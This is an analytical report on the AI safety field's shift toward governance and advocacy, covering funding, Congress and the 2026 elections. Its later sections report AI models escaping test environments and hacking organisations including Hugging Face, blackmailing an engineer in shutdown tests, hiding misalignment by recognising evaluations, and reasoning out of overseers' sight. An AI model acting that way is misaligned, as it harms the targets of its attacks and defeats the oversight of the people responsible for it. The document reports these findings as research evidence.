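There is little sign that people then left governance. McAleese counted about 500 non-technical FTEs in September 2025, eight months after Trump took office. A single count does not rule out a fall from an earlier peak, but several groups were still growing. Legis1, which covers lobbying in Washington, reported that the AI Policy Network, a group worried about AGI, was in its first year of federal advocacy in 2025 and that the field was already crowded. PauseAI's first full-time employee left after a year, but its British chapter was about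 to expand. In mid-2025, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's director ran it largely alone, and its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Over the following year the chapter held two conferences, got 63 British politicians to sign an open letter, and helped organise what it calls the largest AI protest in the world.

The clearest loss was the Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money. That is better evidence about donors than about officials.

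So people stayed when presidents and prime ministers lost interest, and some joined. This weakens the claim that political attention alone drew them in, but does not refute it, partly because Kingdon's account predicts that campaigners will wait for another chance, and partly because the attention never went away completely. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years. Raw Story therefore overstates the lull when it reports that Capitol Hill paid AI little attention between Schumer's briefings and the spring of 2026.

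A month earlier, several members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had taken AGI seriously at a hearing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, calling artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now". Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had frightened many committee members.

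Fear of AGI did not necessarily make lawmakers want a slowdown. According to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army, then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. A listener could take that as an argument for a treaty or for building AGI first.

Agreement between the parties also became rarer. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat who entered the House in January 2023, told NOTUS for *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* that much of the early bipartisanship had stopped within three years. In the members' statements and bills that NOTUS gathered, Democrats mostly wanted more safeguards and Republicans mostly wanted to leave the industry alone. Governance specialists in 2025 still had people to talk to in Congress, but they had much less chance of getting a law passed.

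### Mythos, and what Congress had noticed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Raw Story credits the news with getting Congress's attention.

At a House roundtable that month, Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether the country might be engineering its own destruction by joining the AI race. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, one expert replied that they did not think AI would kill anyone in the room or outside it. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, warned instead that the country could lose its competitive edge unless Congress dealt with the national security problems.

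If the opportunity explanation is right, we should expect new entrants like Beall, who had government experience and came to AI from another field. Mythos probably created more demand for people like him, and for computer security experts, than for alignment researchers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who was briefing European ministries at the time, found that raising the subject of cyberattacks helped him, but that officials did not go beyond that subject. Some asked whether it was just hype. In Kingdon's terms, Mythos had given officials a different problem from the one that most worried the field.

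The AI Policy Network counts the members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or losing control of AI. By mid-2026 the count had reached 40, about 7% of Congress, up from a handful in early 2023. If that handful was five, the count doubled about every thirteen months. Supporters say it doubles every five and a half months, which might be true of a recent stretch but cannot be true of the whole period.

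Most of the 40 had only raised the subject. Segerie thought roughly three had gone much further, and pointed to bills from Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders. The count is also not quite independent of the lobbying, since Tokuda and Johnson were responding to Beall's testimony in June 2025.

A separate study, *What Washington says about AGI*, found about half as many. Its author used one AI model to search for public statements by every member of Congress and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. About 20 scored highly. The author admits the scoring is subjective and noisy, and a stricter threshold would explain much of the difference. Awareness of AGI did not follow party lines. This is compatible with the partisan split NOTUS found, because members who agree that AGI is coming may still disagree about regulating it.

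In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, then signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. Anthropic's models had also left their test environments and hacked other organisations in three incidents. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to the Speaker of the House that the company had failed to notice these incidents for months. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by early September members of both parties were floating proposals in response to fears that developers would lose control of AI.

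### The superintelligence bill and Coxon's resignation

On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Greg Casar introduced the bill that month as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a federal department for AI and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that this would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not become law.

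Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days after Sanders's announcement, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His post on X had more than 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him the next day (*Scoop*, 2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

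AFP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He had therefore been helping to make AI more capable and was not an alignment researcher. He said he was leaving the industry altogether and did not announce a new job in advocacy, so he is neither a mover nor, so far, a new entrant.

Coxon's reasons were closer to adoption pessimism than to despair about research. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given how much pressure their people were under to race. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected a company in a race to have to cut corners. He wanted government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

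Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's post the day after it appeared and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. AFP's summary wrongly attributes this estimate to the company. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, but wrote, "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He stayed in his job, while Coxon, who had never worked on alignment, left.

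Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen found that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from AI company staff. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. Anna Paulina Luna, another Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

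Coxon had little influence on the legislation itself. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on his bill for quite a while, and Sanders had already announced the ban. Common Dreams reported that Sanders "seized on" Coxon's statement to press for it. Hawley's letter to OpenAI that week was about the Hugging Face attack in July. The resignation gave these politicians an occasion to speak, but most of the proposals already existed. In 2023, officials had few proposals to offer when a similar occasion arose.

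The reason this warning spread so widely is less obvious. Jan Leike had said much the same when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about a million. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. Polls in February and March 2026 showed majority opposition for the first time, and in a later survey 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg also suggests a cascade, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

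Both explanations would help political campaigners without anyone learning anything new about alignment. They also make the audience hard to interpret. Lichtenberg at one point treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts, but one person can view a post several times. Someone angry about an electricity bill also may not support a ban on superintelligence.

### The autumn of 2026

Official interest continued after the first week of headlines. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new American body called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control of AI models, and assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up an incident-reporting system. Writing that report and running that system should again increase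 demand for technically trained advisers. Meanwhile, political groups that favour AI safety had become major spenders in the midterm elections. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

British officials responded to Coxon's warning by pointing to the AI Security Institute, which they had already set up. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The same week, Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, said he would step down as chair of a government research agency after taking a full-time job at Anthropic. Political attention can also make people with government experience more valuable to AI companies.

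On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Like Bletchley, the compact would need diplomats, advisers and people who can check models. It falls short of what pause advocates want, and it may also delay binding rules in Britain, since Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill.

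It is much harder to tell whether the attention brought new people into advocacy. Protesters carried Hubinger's estimate to Downing Street in mid-September, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported, but PauseAI UK had been growing for a year by then. Some recruits probably joined more because of the groups' own efforts than because of the news. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, for example, is a participant's account of coming to support PauseAI's approach after a conference with lobbying practice, meetings and a protest. After a rally outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field may not get its way unless it attracts a wider range of people.

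No advocacy group seems to have published membership figures for both before and after September, but several appeals for more people appeared in late November. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) asked readers who could not change jobs to talk to their friends, post on social media and contact their representatives. Wiblin argued that large majorities already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast but did not yet care enough to make politicians act.

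Katja Grace had argued in 2022 that slowing AI was possible. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) presents a draft plan to recruit the public directly through a membership group called Firebell. People would join by endorsing a statement that AI is an emergency, then spread the word in whatever way suited them, perhaps by ringing a bell at eight every evening.

The next day, Vael Gates, founder of the grassroots group Humans in Control, helped compile a survey of such organisations, based mostly on their own descriptions of themselves. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) thought the time left to slow AI down was probably short. Eleven weeks after Coxon's post, Gates still thought too few people were acting on it.

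## Where the money and the jobs were

Gates was appealing for money as well as volunteers at the end of AI safety's best-funded year yet. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small online grantmaking platform, gives estimates for each of the field's main funders, which add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some money twice, because funders also give to each other. More than half of the 2026 money was due to come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which planned to spend over $1 billion on technical research, security and bringing people into the field.

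If people follow funding, the money available in 2026 should have drawn them to alignment research. But the shift towards governance began earlier, and the records for those years are much worse.

### Grant records from 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed Jaan Tallinn's money, and Moskovitz joined him as a funder in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made smaller grants, many of them to individuals. None of the three seems to publish separate yearly totals for technical alignment research, governance research and advocacy, so the table uses several different measures. The columns overlap and can't be added together.

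| Year | Open Philanthropy: listed technical grants, without evaluations | Coefficient Giving: technical research, security and fieldbuilding | SFF: all causes | LTFF: all grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62M | – | – | $5–6M |
| 2023 | $43M | – | $33M | $5–6M |
| 2024 | $11M (projected) | $168M | $41M | $5–6M |
| 2025 | – | $351M | $35M | $1.2M |
| 2026 | – | over $1,000M (expected) | $64M | $0.7M (first half) |

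The figures for listed technical grants come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which uses the foundation's public list and sorts the grants mostly by their names. The larger figures are the foundation's own, from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The SFF and LTFF figures are from Manifund.

Only a rough trend is available for Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2021. In July 2022, *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fitted a straight line to the foundation's yearly totals and projected $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. The same line gives about $53 million for 2021, including both technical and policy grants. Totals for single years can be far from the line because the foundation often records several years' money at once. For example, McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* notes that an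 $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 covered five years.

The field lost one of its biggest donors in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had launched its Future Fund that February, planning to give away at least $100 million in the first year, some of it for AI safety. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new grantmaking bodies that started in 2023, but the first campaign groups of that year still had to look for money soon after the Future Fund collapsed.

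Open Philanthropy's listed technical grants, excluding evaluations and benchmarks, fell by 83% between 2022 and 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of the foundation's technical grants in 2024, and including them roughly triples that year's total. The 83% fall is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that money drove the shift, though an alignment researcher who lost a grant in those years might well have looked for a policy job instead.

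The public list was also badly incomplete. The analysis found $28 million in technical grants for 2024, while Coefficient Giving now says it committed $168 million. The larger figure includes security work, and the analysis probably covered only about ten months, but these differences are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. The foundation adds grants to its list late, and by November 2026 it had not listed several of its largest grants. Because it has not published a comparable figure for 2022, outsiders can't tell whether its technical funding fell.

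The foundation held back technical work for a time, though apparently not because it preferred politics. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, acknowledged that for a year or two the foundation had too few grantmakers and struggled to hire more. When his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready for funding. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser had said much the same about governance.

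In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for technical research and offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available if the proposals were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. Its total for technical research, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled that year to $351 million, over three times what all its AI grants would have totalled on the 2022 trend. In August 2026 alone the foundation committed $352 million. It gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The grant helped bring Irving, a prominent researcher, out of government, where he had worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

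Funding for governance research is much harder to estimate. Coefficient Giving's figures for technical research, security and fieldbuilding exclude its policy grants. The two funds that make most of its AI grants list $409 million for 2025, and subtracting the $351 million would leave $58 million for policy. That figure is unreliable because the lists omit some grants and the categories don't match. Estimates for earlier years are also inconsistent. Longterm Wiki repeats a claim that the foundation spent $46 million on all AI safety work in 2023. Subtracting the $43 million in technical grants would leave under $3 million for everything else, including evaluations and governance.

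Individual grants suggest that governance research also became better funded. Epoch AI got $68 million over three years, more than double the foundation's support over the previous four, and Muehlhauser was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the grant. Whether Epoch counts as a governance organization is disputed, since Green-Lowe had left it out of his count of governance researchers. The Astralis Foundation, which concentrates on international cooperation in Asia and on AI safety and governance in Europe, spent about $30 million in its first 18 months and planned to raise about $100 million in 2026.

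Tallinn is unusually open about wanting to restrict AI. His priorities for SFF include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, alongside technical work such as controls built into computer chips. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of the fund's $34 million in 2025 went to AI. The fund nearly doubled in 2026, but only because Moskovitz put in $29 million. Tallinn put in $34 million, about the size of the whole 2025 fund.

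By contrast, LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. EA Funds, which ran LTFF, has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund.

The Future of Life Institute lists eight grants for 2025, totalling $7.1 million. They include $2.3 million for a research centre on AI risk management and $1 million for the media company HITRECORD. The list excludes the institute's spending on its own campaigns, which may well be its larger contribution to advocacy.

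### How a grant becomes a career

Most people who enter governance never apply to a foundation. Foundations pay for fellowships, which support people while they work at a host organisation for a few months or longer, and some hosts then hire their fellows. Horizon places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. GovAI's fellows do research with its staff. Talos grew out of the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. That fellowship's parent organisation received $461,069 for the programme and its own running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

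This suits a congressional office, which gets a well-informed aide for free. The same foundation may also fund the think tank that later offers the aide a permanent job. A few donors can therefore pay for most of the early career of someone they have never dealt with.

These routes lead mainly to research and government. Most AI safety lobbyists in Washington have at least ten years' experience, and a former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) complained that promising beginners had few ways in. A Horizon fellow may become a lobbyist later, but the programme wasn't set up to train lobbyists.

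Technical organisations can turn a grant into jobs more directly. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research institute FAR.AI announced that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It also planned a technical governance division, so the same grants would expand both technical research and governance work.

Some donors now pay people to change careers. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its programme for this to BlueDot Impact, which offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Manifund reports that applicants wait an average of 12 days for a decision. By November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants of various kinds, averaging about $7,200 each. Nearly all of them dated from 2026, too late to explain a shift that McAleese measured in September 2025.

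Governments pay for many governance jobs, and the foundations' records don't include those salaries. Government institutes also fund alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for this research from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several foundations.

### Applicants and pay

Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, but two funds that make small grants turned down most of their applicants. In July 2026 a new fund called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. A fund for research on corrigibility, which means making AI systems accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Perhaps the shortage is of experienced people who can lead large projects, and beginners still struggle to get funding.

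There don't seem to be good figures comparing governance vacancies with technical ones. In campaigning, at least, the shortage is clearly of paid posts rather than willing people. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer for PauseAI, and da Rui and Fournes say newcomers are arriving faster than the group can absorb them. Fournes worked for PauseAI full time for two years without pay.

Jobs that need technical skills pay more. The company that runs SFF's grant rounds has advertised for software engineers at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. PauseAI says that with $300,000, about the salary of one such engineer, it could keep its executive team for a year and hold two conferences. AI companies can offer shares on top of a salary, and Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it supports to pay more so that they can compete for the best people.

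An alignment researcher who wanted more money would therefore have gone to an AI company, and almost certainly not to a protest group. Money better explains the choices of new entrants. A politics graduate without an offer from Anthropic may well choose to work on AI because a fellowship will pay for it.

### Why advocacy was harder to fund

American law makes it harder to fund lobbying. An ordinary charity may spend at most roughly a fifth of its budget on it. Groups that want to do more can register as social welfare organisations, or 501(c)(4)s, but their donors get no tax deduction. Foundations, company matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money already promised to charity) often cannot give to them. The former CAIP employee estimated that about 38% of American giving comes through these channels.

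The rules matter more in AI safety than one would expect from that figure, because the field depends heavily on foundations. But a determined foundation can still support lobbyists. Open Philanthropy, for example, made large grants to both the charitable and lobbying arms of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington.

The same former employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, with a 90% range of 1 to 15% because funders do not report every political grant and private donors report almost none. Direct lobbying received under 2% of the funding in the public grant lists. Someone who knew the funders guessed 2.5%, with a likely range of 1 to 10%. If the whole field receives a guessed $800 million a year, 2.5% would be about $20 million. A wider definition of advocacy that includes efforts to persuade the public might raise the share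 to between 5 and 15%. "Under 3%" is therefore a fair guess for lobbying but probably too low for all advocacy.

In 2024 donors were eager to give CAIP six-figure sums, and it hired more staff. In 2025 nearly all of those donors turned it down, and it closed because it had run out of money.

The former employee began writing about the closure believing that funders were broadly against advocacy, but came to think this was too strong. Several people who knew the funders blamed CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. One person who left had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation in the next few years, and was not excited about the team. Other advocacy groups did not seem to have the same trouble raising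 money, which is the best evidence that CAIP was partly at fault.

The funders also had very high standards. They wanted outstanding leaders, and staff who already had long experience of AI safety or Congress. Segerie, who runs a similar organisation in France, did not understand why nobody would fund CAIP, because he thought its strategy was sound and its results impressive. SFF, however, had funded CAIP more than once. Both explanations are probably true, because hiring mistakes do the most harm to a group that has to persuade donors it is exceptional.

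Funders were this careful because a bad campaign can do more harm than a bad research project, which mostly wastes money. It can turn a political party against AI safety or leave the country with a flawed law. Congress is slow to undo its mistakes, and has on average fully repealed less than one law per two-year session. Some funders also worried that a clumsy group could use up scarce meeting time with Congress that a better group needed. CAIP's defenders replied that the group had courted both parties, that a law can include an expiry date, and that AI would become a partisan issue whether or not the group lobbied.

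SFF has since become more cautious, even though Tallinn wants to restrict AI. In 2026 it began consulting a panel of outside organisations about grants that might do more harm than good. The company that runs its rounds also says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. This could exclude some protest groups, depending on who decides what is inflammatory.

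Green-Lowe thought the funders felt more comfortable with researchers. He looked up the careers of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, SFF, LTFF, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic. He counted someone with two to four years of political work as half a political expert and someone with about a year as 15% of one. This gave him the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts, a ratio of almost four to one. That was close to the ratio of researchers to advocates he had found among governance staff.

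The similarity is weak evidence of bias, because funders who sincerely thought research was more useful would also hire researchers and give them grants. Green-Lowe classified the grantmakers himself, mostly from LinkedIn and staff pages, shortly after several of them had declined to save his organisation.

His case for more advocates doesn't depend on the census. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, in some cases several years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to lawmakers. If all eleven were good ideas, paying for a twelfth proposal would not help much. Segerie similarly complained that senior people often told him others were already covering a particular institution, but he sometimes found that this meant one person had given one talk there in 2023.

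The funders have since hired some of the expertise Green-Lowe wanted. Open Philanthropy recruited a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund CAIP, and Longview advertised for a policy expert that June. In 2026 Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney in charge of its AI policy work in Washington. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank there. This might not satisfy Green-Lowe, who does not count think-tank research as political experience.

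PauseAI had much less money than CAIP. Da Rui and Fournes say it had spent under $600,000 since 2023, in more than 15 countries. The grant to Resolution was over 250 times that amount. In mid-2026 they warned that PauseAI had only enough money to last until October. It could survive on $300,000 a year. With about $1 million it could hire organisers and a fundraiser, and losing a single grant would no longer force it to close. With $3.5 million it could run its first paid campaigns.

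PauseAI does not seem to have announced whether it raised the money. Its French branch was better protected than the rest because it employed its own staff and had more than a hundred paying members.

The comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal show how an advocate's reputation can affect donations. One commenter, who accused Holly Elmore of unfair personal attacks, refused to donate to PauseAI while it shared a name with her separate group, PauseAI US. Another read Elmore's posts on X and liked many of them. A laboratory with an outspoken director might have the same trouble, though public advocacy isn't normally its main work.

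### The 2026 election money

Much of the largest political spending came from the AI industry. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

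People who wanted regulation started their own committees. By mid-October 2026, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). A slightly later count in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $44.4 million for super PACs that favoured regulation and $27.9 million for those that supported the industry. Gage's first figure is probably lower than Curi's because it covers only the super PACs' independent spending.

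Neither total measures what people worried about extinction were willing to pay. Gage separates safety groups from "AI populists", who object mainly to the people who control AI. The populists' Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million, partly from teachers' unions and employees of AI companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the main safety network. That is twice the estimate for all direct lobbying in a year, and it came from a company that the proposed laws would regulate. To avoid this kind of conflict of interest in its policy grants, Coefficient Giving by default gives away any stake it acquires in an AI company.

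Some donors gave in response to their opponents' fundraising. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he donated after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when the crypto industry's money had made many candidates afraid to oppose it. On the other side, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's own staff had revolted.

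Hashim and Irwin reported that by October, Leading the Future had gone a whole quarter without new donations. It had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores in a New York race, which he lost to a candidate who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In November it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Public First's Democratic candidates won, but most of its Republican candidates lost.

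Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, another populist group, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that most of the ten were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Many would probably have lost even without the groups' opposition.

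This money probably created few jobs, since super PACs spend most of it on advertising. But donating let technical researchers support political campaigns without changing jobs. The donors included Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI. Headcounts don't show when a full-time alignment researcher gives part of their salary to a political campaign.

### Whether people followed the money

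Some funding for governance research arrived almost a year before ChatGPT. In December 2021, Open Philanthropy supported a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University Policy Fellowship (2021)* puts the grant at $246,564, and a second grant of $239,061 followed. The sums were small, but they meant that people already had a paid way into policy work when politicians took an interest in 2023.

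The protest groups began with volunteers and looked for donors later. PauseAI started as an online chat server in 2023, then raised enough to hire two contractors. Those founders did not join for the money, but limited funding has restricted how many of them can make a living from the work. CAIP is a mixed case because Larsen had argued for buying time before the organisation existed, but donors then paid for its expansion, and most of its staff needed other jobs once the donations stopped.

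Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, expects a wave of new donations to the field. Since 2025 it has been expanding organisations in preparation, because they need time to hire. Through Project Tailwind, it is looking for people to start new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It particularly wants founders who work at AI companies. Halcyon Futures, a smaller funder that also helps to launch organisations, says it has supported 200 career changes.

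A better test would compare the date of each grant with the recipient's hiring dates. *Announcing Trace* introduces a database that could help, with more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients since 2003, although some of the amounts are rough guesses. Somebody would still have to collect the hiring dates.

The next headcount will be a cruder test of whether jobs follow grants. Most of the traceable new money has gone to technical work, and training programmes were expected to produce several times as many technical fellows as governance fellows in 2026. If jobs do follow grants, governance's share of the headcount should stop rising and may fall. If it keeps rising, something other than money is probably attracting people to governance.

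## Why most technical researchers stayed, and why some opposed the shift

McAleese's count of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while MIRI turned to politics and the first pause groups formed. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), a meeting in December 2025 drew over 300 researchers, about half as many as McAleese had counted in the whole technical field.

Nobody seems to have surveyed these researchers about why they stayed. Some have written that they think alignment is solvable, or at least worth attempting. Others have skills that would be mostly wasted on lobbying, or work at companies where they have influence and can study the newest models. A growing number expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research.

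### How hard alignment looks from inside the field

People who stayed in technical research are often quite frightened. Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones.

Paul Christiano held a similar view when he returned to running the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Returning to ARC*, he guessed a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. One reader objected that existing methods already fail, since Christiano had written that today's systems are not aligned with human intent. Christiano replied that today's systems will not take over, and that developers could push the methods much harder than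 they do.

On these numbers, existing methods can probably work, which is a good reason to improve them. Christiano also thought it fairly likely that the methods could work in principle but AI would take over anyway because companies applied them badly. This view is close to adoption pessimism and supports regulation as well as research. MIRI's leaders had a low opinion of nearly every method, so they had much less reason to stay in technical research.

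### What the 2026 experiments found

Anthropic had tested its models in fictional dilemmas, some of which gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

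More surprisingly, training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training it on the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on test-like examples. Alignment researchers badly want this kind of generalisation because they cannot train a model on every situation it will meet.

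The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. That is a large improvement, but a system that blackmails people in nearly a fifth of such tests is still unsafe.

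OpenAI got worse results from a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model given extra training on documents about aligned AIs with a version trained on documents about misaligned ones. The two scored about the same on realistic tests of conversation and independent work. The misaligned documents made behaviour worse in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues had found that their improvements survived later training. They used different documents and a different model, so the method may depend on details that nobody yet understands.

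Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues had found, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens, while they had found a few methods that carried over to new situations and an obvious one that mostly didn't.

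Lindsey reported that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Overseers who read a model's written reasoning will therefore miss more.

Good test scores can mislead too. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, recalled in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it recognized them as tests. Anthropic had also trained the model on cases resembling the blackmail test, so its near-zero blackmail rate is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

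Misbehaviour outside the laboratory was more worrying. In 2026, Anthropic models hacked other organisations during security tests that were run without the models' usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the hacking to poor operational security and two faults in alignment: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

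These results support continuing the research more than they support expecting it to finish in time. Some methods clearly beat others, and researchers can find out which. But the best evidence of generalisation comes from older models, and Christiano worries about systems far more capable than any in these experiments.

### Skills and employers

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction as AI advanced, but both chose other technical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind described giving up the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. They would instead choose problems on the way to AGI that they were better placed than others to work on. Lindsey's team at Anthropic moved from a long-term plan to fully understand neural networks towards work that could help within 6 to 18 months, such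 as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave.

An interpretability researcher who makes such a change keeps most of a hard-won skill, while one who becomes a lobbyist loses much of it and competes with people who have spent ten years in Washington. Clay's data on fellowships fit this explanation: people who took a second fellowship mostly stayed on the same side of the field. But they may also have stayed because employers wanted previous experience or because they liked the work.

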